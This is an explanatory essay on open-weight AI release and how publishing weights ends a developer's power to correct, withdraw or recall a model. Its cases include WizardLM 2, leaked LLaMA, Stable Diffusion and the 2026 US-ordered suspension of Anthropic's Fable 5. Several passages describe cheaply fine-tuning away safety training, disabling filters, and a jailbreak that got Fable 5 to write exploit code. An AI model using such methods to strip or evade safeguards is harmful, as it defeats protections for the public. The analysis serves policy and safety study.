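# Open-weight AI release and the loss of the power to withdraw a model

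## Model weights and the powers that depend on holding them

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine what it does, so that anyone can download and run it. Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. Anthropic's Claude is a hosted model, which means the weights stay on servers that the company or its partners control, and people reach the model through an app or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. Developers, governments and researchers disagree about which form of release is better, and much of the disagreement is about what happens when something goes wrong. A company can correct or switch off a model that runs only on servers under its control, but it can't do this to copies that other people have downloaded.

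### What weights are and what a download transfers

A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, by doing many calculations. The weights are the adjustable numbers in those calculations. The model can be written as y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, y the output, f the architecture (the order of the calculations) and θ the full set of weights. Training sets θ by running the model on many examples, as NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explained in its 2024 report on open weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight release, says the weights adjust how much priority the model gives to different aspects of its input.

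Finding good values for θ is expensive. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), but copying θ costs almost nothing. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. They take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 405 gigabytes if the user rounds them to one byte each. Either version fits on an ordinary hard drive.

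Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. Because it starts from weights that already work, it takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch. A law firm can fine-tune a model to draft contracts, and speakers of a minority language can improve a model that handles their language badly. Fine-tuning can also remove behaviour, including a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

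Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from a model that no outsider can use to one whose weights, data and code anyone may use without restriction. For control, the important line is between the fourth level and the fifth. At the fourth, customers can fine-tune the model through an API, but the altered version stays with the developer. At the fifth, they can download the weights. People often call such models "open source", which is usually inaccurate, since most developers keep back the training data and code, and Meta attaches restrictive licences to Llama. A developer that publishes the weights loses control of the model even if it withholds the data and code or restricts the licence.

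Whoever downloads the weights can run the model and change it without asking the developer. The holder can also merge it with another model, compress it, connect it to tools and pass the result on. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) points out that none of this needs the developer's cooperation or even its knowledge. The downloaded model runs without the developer's monitoring, its servers or any filters on them, which appeals to many users. A clinic can process patient records without sending them to another company, and the model it tested in March will be the same in June, whereas a hosted model can change without notice, as *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) observes. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI mentions crop-yield prediction and medical imaging in the global South among the applications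 that open weights have enabled.

### The developer's powers, one by one

According to Toh and Jain, a developer that hosts a model can monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. Once someone downloads the model, the developer loses each of these powers "with respect to that copy". A company that publishes weights and also sells access to the same model through an API keeps these powers over the API but not over the downloaded copies, so a customer it bans from the API can still download the model.

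Most of the other powers depend on monitoring, since a company can hardly act on misuse it cannot see. Requests to a hosted model pass through the host's servers, where the host can look for patterns of abuse and trace them to an account. Solaiman and colleagues also count this as a risk, because it raises worries about surveillance and the handling of sensitive data. A copy on someone else's machine need not send anything back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, suggests some substitutes, such as watching for abuse on comparable hosted models and tracking modified versions that people post in public, but accepts that these do not fully make up for the loss.

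A company that hosts a model can check who its customers are, slow them down or cut them off through their accounts. People who run downloaded weights don't need an account, so the company can't block them this way. Tse and colleagues sort the possible users by their means, from ordinary people who run whatever others have prepared to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. An open release gives all of them access at once, and they can help one another. For example, a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for people without that skill to run.

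How releasing a model's weights affects the power to add a safeguard depends on where the safeguard sits. Filters that screen requests and answers are programs separate from the model, and a host can install a new one for all its users. A developer can publish filters alongside open weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially disable them. Safety training, by contrast, is in the weights themselves. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says nobody can easily separate such safeguards from the model, so they are included in the download.

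It is doubtful that safeguards trained into a model survive once others hold its weights. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model from 2023, for less than $200 of computing. Tse and colleagues add that an attacker does not need to collect harmful examples for such training, because the safety-trained model will write them if prompted in the right way. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data seems to hold up better. Bengio and colleagues report that it can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences that developers add later, though the model may lose some useful abilities. A user can still give the model the missing information while using it. The developer also has to filter the data before release, and afterwards cannot add anything to copies it does not hold.

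When a company patches or retrains a hosted model, it replaces the file on its servers, and every customer then gets the corrected version. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected file, but the holders of the old one decide whether to switch. Bengio and colleagues stress that a firm that builds an open model into its software inherits the model's flaws, and that the developer cannot guarantee the firm will adopt the fix. When many products are built on a few base models, one uncorrected flaw can cause failures in all of them at once.

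Rolling back is simpler than patching, because the company only has to restore an older version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights the same year and which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to use it.

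The last power is to shut the model down. If only the developer holds the weights, it can end everyone's access by no longer serving the model. After an open release, the developer can still switch off its own servers and delete its own download page, but copies elsewhere keep working because they depend on neither.

### Changing one copy and changing all of them

Releasing a model's weights lets more people retrain it but leaves nobody able to change or stop all the copies. The developer still has the file and can retrain the model, as can anyone who has downloaded it and can pay for the computing. A hospital that finds a fault in its copy can try to correct it without waiting for the developer.

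A hosted model may run on thousands of machines, but one party controls the model on all of them. If several independent parties hold copies, changing every copy requires each of them to agree, and a single refusal leaves a working copy from which others can be made. No one knows how many parties hold copies. A download counter records only transfers from one site, so it misses copies passed on privately and counts repeated downloads by the same firm separately.

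These powers depend on the host being the only one with the weights, which requires keeping them secure as well as choosing not to publish them. Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of published ones, and that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. They knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. A developer that has kept its weights secure can still publish them later, but it cannot reverse publication, which is why Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional".

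### Withdrawal and recall

Withdrawing a model means ending its supply from a given source, such as a download page, while recalling it means ending the use of copies that others already hold. The distinction hardly matters for a hosted model, because customers never hold a copy and lose access when the host stops serving it. A developer can withdraw an open-weight model in minutes, but people who have already downloaded it can keep using it. The everyday sense of recall, in which buyers return a faulty product such as a kettle, does not carry over well to model weights, because a person who sends back a file may still have it.

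Bengio and colleagues write that once weights are available for public download, there is no way to carry out a "wholesale rollback" of all existing copies. They add that platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which makes copies harder to find and puts a significant barrier in front of many casual malicious users. Motivated people can still get the model if somebody has stored it or posted it elsewhere. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* states without qualification that retracting access "is not possible" after open release. That is right about recalling copies, but it omits that withdrawal can make a model harder to get. Casper and colleagues take the more qualified view, since ending service can make a model much less accessible even though existing copies remain in use.

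It is hard to say how much less accessible removal makes a model, and Bengio and colleagues do not quantify the barrier. GitHub argued in a comment to NTIA that most of what people post online stays obscure by default and that platforms largely govern whether anyone finds it, which suggests that removal could make a model much harder to find. But GitHub is itself such a platform, and a developer can avoid platforms altogether. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single party can stop the distribution.

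Some power over use remains after release. Hosting platforms can take down a model or its modified versions, and Tse and colleagues regard these platforms and the companies that build on a model as the main remaining means of control. Licences can forbid particular uses, but they are hard to enforce, and the restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. Commercial hosts and data centres can refuse to run a model, which matters most for large and heavily used models because they are the most likely to need such facilities. Hardware requirements also prevent some people from running a model at all. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight specialised processors, which would cost about $200,000, excluding servers.

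The hardware barrier is the only one of these that nobody has to enforce. But it does little against a well-funded group, and Solaiman and colleagues note that smaller models derived from DeepSeek's R1 run on a personal computer.

### Private and public control

With a hosted model, every power described above belongs to a company. Under private control the company also decides when to use them, while under public control a government, or another body answerable to the public, makes that decision or can compel the company to act. A state can have a hosted model corrected or stopped without holding the weights if it has legal authority over the company that holds them, and a single order to that company will then affect every user. Whether a state has that authority depends on its laws and on where the company operates. In the European Union, for example, the Commission's powers to enforce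 the AI Act were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on Bengio and colleagues' work.

After an open release, the state can still give the company an order, but the company cannot carry it out on copies that others hold. The state can instead regulate the holders. *Responsibility follows control*, a blog post on open-weight models, cites an Axios report that US officials had considered measures that could restrict American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Such measures could bind firms under US jurisdiction, but they would not affect copies abroad and would be hard to enforce against copies on private computers.

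Many powers over a model end when its weights are published, so what happens beforehand matters more. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws this conclusion from the irreversibility of release. Before release, one company still holds the only copies, and a reviewer with the power to refuse could still stop the release. Seven cases from 2024 to 2026 bear on how open release changes the choice between private and public control of AI models, and on whether the decision to release should be reviewed publicly before it is made. They include attempts to take models back, releases that went through different kinds of review, and laws that claim a power to stop a release or recall a model.

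## WizardLM 2 (2024): a developer deletes weights that others have already copied

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published a family of language models called WizardLM 2, then deleted the weights within hours because they had skipped a safety test that the company requires. Other people had already downloaded the files and uploaded copies to the same platforms. Microsoft fully controlled its own download pages and acted quickly, so the case is a fairly clean test of what withdrawing a model can achieve after release.

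### From release to re-upload

The team worked at Microsoft Research Asia, in Beijing. Its release post, WizardLM (2024), announced three models, with 141 billion, about 70 billion and about 7 billion weights. The largest, WizardLM-2 8x22B, is a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, which Mistral AI had published the week before. In the team's own blind comparisons, people rated its answers slightly below those of a recent GPT-4, which OpenAI offered only as a hosted model, and well above those of Command R Plus, a leading open-weight model of the time. These ratings gave people good reason to download the model quickly.

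The team seems to have posted only two of the three models, so others would have had no copy of the third, the 70B model, to re-upload. A Hugging Face commenter hoped that Microsoft would come back with the 70B model "they missed in the first run", and Ollama, a service that distributes models for people to run on their own computers, still listed it as "coming soon" in April 2026.

Accounts differ on the day of release. The team's post is dated Monday 15 April, but a report by The Information, quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), gives Tuesday. The time difference between Beijing and the United States may explain this. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* says only that the deletion came "a few hours later". On 16 April the team apologised on X, in a message reproduced in Android Authority's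 *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024). The team wrote that it had not released a model for months, did not know the new release process well, and had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces insulting, threatening or otherwise offensive text. It promised to finish the test quickly.

By then copies were spreading. A Hugging Face user called alpindale uploaded the 8x22B model on 16 April. Another, lucyknada, posted the 7B, and a third, dreamgen, duplicated lucyknada's version. According to Android Authority, the WizardLM project's chat server appeared to link to a list of mirrors. Other users compressed the largest model to run on smaller machines and posted files to help others do the same.

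The licence probably made these copies lawful. The team had released the 8x22B and 7B models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the work. Under its terms, this permission is irrevocable. Microsoft might have argued that the researchers had no authority to grant it, but there is no public sign that the company did so or asked the platforms to remove the copies. It declined to comment to 404 Media.

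### The approval the team had skipped

According to the report that Slashdot quotes, an employee familiar with the process said Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve any AI model before the company publishes it. The employee said the board tests whether the model can carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent or disturbing content.

A few months earlier, in a document for the UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) had described a body with the same name, a joint Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board whose processes the two companies had set up in 2021. The board had to review any model that reached certain levels of capability before its first release. The teams documented the risks they had found and how they had measured and mitigated them, including the results of adversarial testing where appropriate. GPT-4 went through this review. It isn't clear that WizardLM 2 should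 have gone to the same board, since the joint board dealt with frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, and the employee described a rule for all models. Microsoft may have widened the board's remit or run a separate board under the same name.

Whichever board it was, the researchers could upload the weights without its approval, so the rule worked only if they remembered to follow it. Microsoft may also have bypassed the joint board on purpose in an earlier case. Madhyamam Online, summarising an investigation by the New Yorker, reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. This account is second-hand, but if it is right, skipping review had different consequences in that case, because users in India reached GPT-4 only through Bing and Microsoft could have ended the test at any time by switching it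 off.

Much of Microsoft's safety process depended on being able to withdraw a model. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), published the month after the WizardLM 2 release, recommends giving an application to a limited number of users before releasing it more widely in phases. It also lists continuous monitoring and "technical mechanisms for rolling applications back". These precautions are sensible for a hosted product but do not work for published weights. Before publishing weights, the company therefore has to catch faults in review that it could find and fix later in a hosted product.

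Microsoft did carry out such reviews for other open-weight models, as OpenAI later did for gpt-oss. Microsoft's Phi-3 models came out in the same month as WizardLM 2. The company's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the Phi team tested each candidate, had specialists attack it, trained it further on examples based on the weaknesses they found, and tested it again. After several rounds, the Phi-3 models produced on average 75% less harmful content. The team also compared the candidates with models already on the market and considered how to release them. So Microsoft knew how to review an open release but had not made sure that every team did so.

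Later in 2024 Microsoft introduced an internal tool that combines its requirements in one workflow, and in September it added a dashboard to track whether teams complete them. It is unclear whether WizardLM 2 prompted this. Teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases to the company's experts that year, and at that volume it seems unwise to rely on people's memories. But a dashboard only records when a team skips a requirement. To prevent that, a company would have to stop teams from publishing a model under its name until reviewers had approved it.

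### What a toxicity test found

OctoAI, a company that sold access to open-weight models, had started hosting WizardLM 2 just before Microsoft deleted it, and kept it running. OctoAI then arranged for Vijil, a firm that evaluates AI systems, to test the 8x22B model for toxicity. Vijil used 9,900 prompts from a public dataset, human experts and a model built to write hostile prompts. Software judged whether each answer was toxic.

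WizardLM 2 scored 98.33 out of 100, against 89.46 for the base Mixtral model the team had built it from. The gap was widest on prompts meant to draw out insults, where WizardLM 2 passed 96.5% of the time and the base model 75.6%. WizardLM 2 did slightly worse in one category, adversarial attacks, where it passed 96% of the time and the base model 100%. That category had only 50 prompts, so the difference was two answers.

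OctoAI also gives a score of 92.93 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an older open-weight model that Mistral AI had trained to follow instructions, but this appears to be a mistake. The other two overall scores are plain averages of the nine category results, and the same calculation for Mixtral gives 98.49, slightly above WizardLM 2. A fairer conclusion is that WizardLM 2 was about as clean as an ordinary open chat model of its day, and much cleaner than its own base model. OctoAI also had a commercial interest in a good result, since it was offering WizardLM 2 to customers.

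The release therefore seems to have carried little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond that already posed by other models and tools, at least for offensive language. Anyone who wanted a more abusive model could download the base Mixtral. Vijil did not test whether WizardLM 2 could help with other harms, such as a cyberattack. Microsoft also could not have known the result when it released the weights. If the test had revealed a serious danger, the company would have had no better way to recall the copies people had already made. The WizardLM team does not appear to have published its own result or restored the official download.

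### The copies in 2026

Both of the copied models were still available two years later. In April 2026 Ollama offered the 7B and the 8x22B and listed 615,400 downloads. A July 2026 copy of alpindale's Hugging Face page, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, shows 9,808 downloads in the preceding month. Some of this demand may have come from people curious about a model that Microsoft had deleted. OctoAI noticed a surge of interest right after the deletion, as Reddit users asked for a model they assumed was toxic.

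Companies also went on selling access to it. In May 2026, OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B*, a listing on a marketplace for hosted models, showed a price of $0.62 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Featherless' *WizardLM-2-8x22B* (2024), a page from another commercial host, offers alpindale's copy. OpenRouter states that no provider has served the model there since 18 November 2026. Customers have probably moved to newer models. People who depended on OpenRouter lost access, but any company with the weights can start serving the model again.

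### LLaMA, Stable Diffusion and Gemma

Microsoft's researchers had chosen to publish their model, whereas Meta's LLaMA spread through a leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of the first version of LLaMA, its large language model, only to researchers it approved case by case. In early March someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* describes how all four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights, then spread over BitTorrent. Meta had already sent the files to outsiders, so no one had to break into its servers to leak them.

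Vice reported that Meta appeared to be filing takedown requests, one of which is in GitHub's public archive. In that request, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (20 March 2023), a firm acting for Meta claimed copyright in LLaMA and asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a repository that it said hosted the model or helped people download it. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories because most of the copies other users had made of llama-dl allegedly infringed in the same way.

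Meta could demand so much removal in one letter because it had never allowed the public to share LLaMA's weights. Microsoft had a much weaker claim because it had released WizardLM 2 under Apache 2.0. Even in Meta's case, GitHub could do nothing about the torrents. Before the notice, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, had told CyberScoop that LLaMA was in the worst position of all, still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. Takedowns probably make this imbalance worse, since they mostly deter people who would rather not use a leaked copy.

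The company Runway posted the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images, on Hugging Face in October 2022 and deleted its repository there in August 2024 without a public explanation. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory had reported links to images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the dataset from which the model's training images came. It recommended that, where feasible, people stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safeguards. After Runway's deletion, other users put up a copy on Hugging Face, labeled as a mirror of the old repository with no connection to Runway. For many users, the main effect of the withdrawal was that software that fetched the model from Runway's address stopped working until someone changed the address.

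WizardLM 2 was public for a few hours and Stable Diffusion 1.5 for almost two years, and copies of both remained available after they were deleted. Deleting a model quickly reduces the number of people who have the file, which may matter for an obscure model that nobody has saved. But a model that people want can become available again if just one person who downloaded it reposts it.

In late October 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that Gemma, the company's family of open-weight models, had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. Google said that Gemma was meant for developers and that non-developers had been using the site to ask it factual questions. Developers could still use the model through Google's API, and anyone could still download the weights from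 sites such as Hugging Face.

The response made some sense as a way to keep casual users from treating Gemma as a source of facts, but it did not correct the model. Someone with the same version on a laptop could still ask the same question and get a similar false answer. Blackburn had asked Google to shut down the model until the company could control it, but Google could shut it down only on the services it ran itself.

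### Licences and voluntary updates

A developer could try to keep some control over a released model through its licence terms. In the original licence for Stable Diffusion, the CreativeML Open RAIL-M of August 2022, the licensor "reserves the right to restrict (remotely or otherwise) usage of the Model" when a user breaks the licence. The licensor may also update the model electronically and modify its output through updates, and users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. As written, these terms come close to giving the licensor the powers of a company that hosts a model.

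The licensor had no technical means of using these rights, because a downloaded model runs without contacting its developer. The developer could write software that checks for permission before loading the weights, but users could load them with different software. Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images, which users could disable by changing a little code. To impose a remote restriction that users could not remove, the developer would have to keep an essential part of the model on its own servers, and the model would then no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

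The licensor could still sue, but it would have to find the user, prove what happened on a private computer and file in the right country. That is feasible against a large company but hardly against thousands of anonymous individuals. Another weakness of the duty to use the latest version is that people may prefer the old one. Stability AI, the company behind much of Stable Diffusion's development, filtered explicit images out of the training data for version 2.0, released in November 2022. Many users complained about the results and stayed with 1.5.

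A licence is more useful when a third party can act on it, as GitHub did for Meta. Hosting platforms can also remove a model under their own content rules, whatever its licence allows. But the Stable Diffusion licence expressly permits anyone to redistribute the model if they pass on the restrictions on use, so the person who set up the mirror did not need Runway's consent. Nor could Runway put everyone who kept a copy in breach of the licence by deleting its own.

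EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, all public institutions, released the Swiss language model Apertus in September 2025 with open weights under Apache 2.0. People may ask the developers to delete personal data that the model could reproduce. Retraining the model after each request would be expensive and would not change the copies that others hold, so the developers ask users to cooperate instead. They offer a filter, a file of hashes (short codes computed from the data), which users' software can use to recognise the data and remove it from the model's answers. The file does not list the data itself. The developers strongly advise users to download the filter and apply it every six months.

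This correction is more practical than replacing the weights. The file is small, the model otherwise behaves as before, and a company that has to comply with data protection law has its own reason to install it. Users who don't care, or who want the personal data, can leave the filter off. There seem to be no public figures on how many users apply it. The developers could count downloads of the file, but not how many copies of Apertus run without it. Public ownership does not help, because the Swiss institutions have no more access to other people's copies than Microsoft has.

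## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026): a government has hosted models switched off

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most capable models, and within about five hours no customer anywhere could use them. Anthropic and its cloud partners held the only known copies of the weights. Access to the more widely used model returned two and a half weeks later, after Anthropic had changed its safeguards, and the change applied to every user at once. A developer that releases a model's weights openly gives up this power to withdraw or change the model for everyone.

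### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to some members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and institutions that use Anthropic's models to find and fix software weaknesses.

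According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. An official said the administration then spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Both accounts could be true, but they come from unnamed sources who each have an interest in defending their own side's actions.

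Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. CNN's Gold reported the shutdown the next day in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (2026), and the end of the controls on 30 June in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

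### Why an order about foreigners reached everyone

Lutnick's letter required a licence for any "export, re-export or domestic transfer" of the two models, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported, with penalties for failing to comply. It did not tell Anthropic to switch anything off. The licence requirement covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

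The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking connections from other countries. Such blocking is imperfect anyway, because users can hide their location with a virtual private network. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, points out that people open an account with an email address and a form that does not ask for nationality. Anthropic would have had to check immigration status as well as nationality, because the export rules do not count lawful residents as foreign, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* But the order took effect immediately.

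Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, allows that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but it is hard to think of a narrower measure that Anthropic could have built that evening and relied on for compliance.

The shutdown also affected people who had never opened an Anthropic account. Many companies build software on a model's API, and National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to look for tools that might still be calling the two models. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so many of these companies could switch to Claude Opus 4.8. Public control in this case meant control by one country's government, and users in allied countries also lost access although their own governments had no part in the decision.

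### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Officials worried that the jailbreak gave Fable 5's users some of the abilities Anthropic had reserved for Mythos 5, which can find and exploit software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled people. Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) describes a wider concern about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. The administration did not restrict rival models in the same way because it believed none surpassed Mythos.

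Officials also blamed Anthropic's attitude. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, one complained that the company had been unwilling to address the problem. Another person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the fault or paused access. By this account, the government issued the order only after Anthropic had refused to use its own control over the models.

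Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find weaknesses in software, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same weaknesses. Every model it tested could write the exploit, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system ask every day.

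If Anthropic's tests are right, the abilities described in Amazon's report added almost no risk, since anyone could get them by downloading Kimi K2.7. But Anthropic ran the tests on its own behalf, and they covered only the weaknesses in that report. Officials could reasonably have worried that someone would develop a narrow bypass into a broader one. Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but that someone would probably find one eventually. That likelihood is a good reason to keep a model where its developer can switch it off, even if Amazon's finding did not justify switching it off in June.

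Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It complained that this order met none of those conditions, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases of leading models.

### A private letter and an untested legal theory

The government did not publish the order, but Bloomberg published it on 16 June, four days after Anthropic received it. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department often sends such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never sent one this broad.

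Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence users in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. He also cited a section of a 2018 statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review finds the regulation an odd choice, because the order covered foreigners of every nationality and the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

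The legal question is whether a company exports a model by letting a foreigner prompt it. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States is legally treated as exporting it to that person's home country. Handing over the weights would probably count. But a person who uses Fable 5 sees only its answers, and the Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service that the export rules do not cover.

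The government could reply that a model's answers can give away its abilities. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code, the form of software that computers run. With a lot of work, a skilled person can use object code to partly reconstruct the source code that people write, yet the deemed export rule exempts object code. If object code doesn't count as a release despite this, it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers count as one.

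Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government, calling the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. Rozenshtein has also suggested that each answer from a model might itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to make something the export rules already restrict. But Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not mention particular answers.

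On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evidence behind the order, its legal basis and the criteria for lifting it. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they also asked whether the department had followed the public notice process the 2018 statute requires, and whether unrestricted open-weight models had similar abilities. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", but he did not describe that evaluation.

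The secrecy made the government's motives hard to judge. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, according to Fortune (2026). Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less willing to tell the government about their models. That would be a serious problem, because officials need to know what a model can do before they decide whether to stop it.

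One customer, a Californian company called Legion LegalTech that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, after negotiating with Anthropic.

### How access came back

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list or to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use it again. A source told Reuters that the list had more than 100 companies and institutions, many of them already in Project Glasswing. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

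The order makes sense if the aim was to help defenders first, because a short list of known organisations is much easier to supervise than the public. But the government did not explain how it chose those organisations. OpenAI had just limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to partners the government approved, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he supported extensive safety testing but did not like the government "picking the customers".

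For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says it stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often than before during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that strong, the new classifier may have done less to improve security than to give both sides a way to settle.

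Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models for testing, report serious jailbreaks to it quickly, and set aside computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale measures how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first measure, given what Anthropic found when it tested Kimi K2.7.

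On 30 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models. According to Frenkel and Swanson's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*, the letter reserves the department's right to reconsider if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change. That threat is credible because Anthropic still holds the weights and could switch the models off again just as quickly.

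### What users concluded

Some customers decided that relying on one hosted model was a mistake. According to TechSpot, Legion told the court that each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive. That is a little hard to believe, since the model had been on sale for only three days, though a company can quickly rebuild its product around a new model. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of a music software company, told the newspaper Dawn that losing Fable 5 showed him how dependent he had become, and that the episode was "a powerful moment" for open models as an alternative. Open models are attractive because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy.

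Dawn also reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of open-weight models, now leads there. Developers on OpenRouter were moving away from the three American companies, but the figures do not show that the shutdown caused the move, because most of the period came before 12 June. Price was already drawing people to open models, and the Chinese company Z.ai released a strong one, GLM-5.2, at about the same time.

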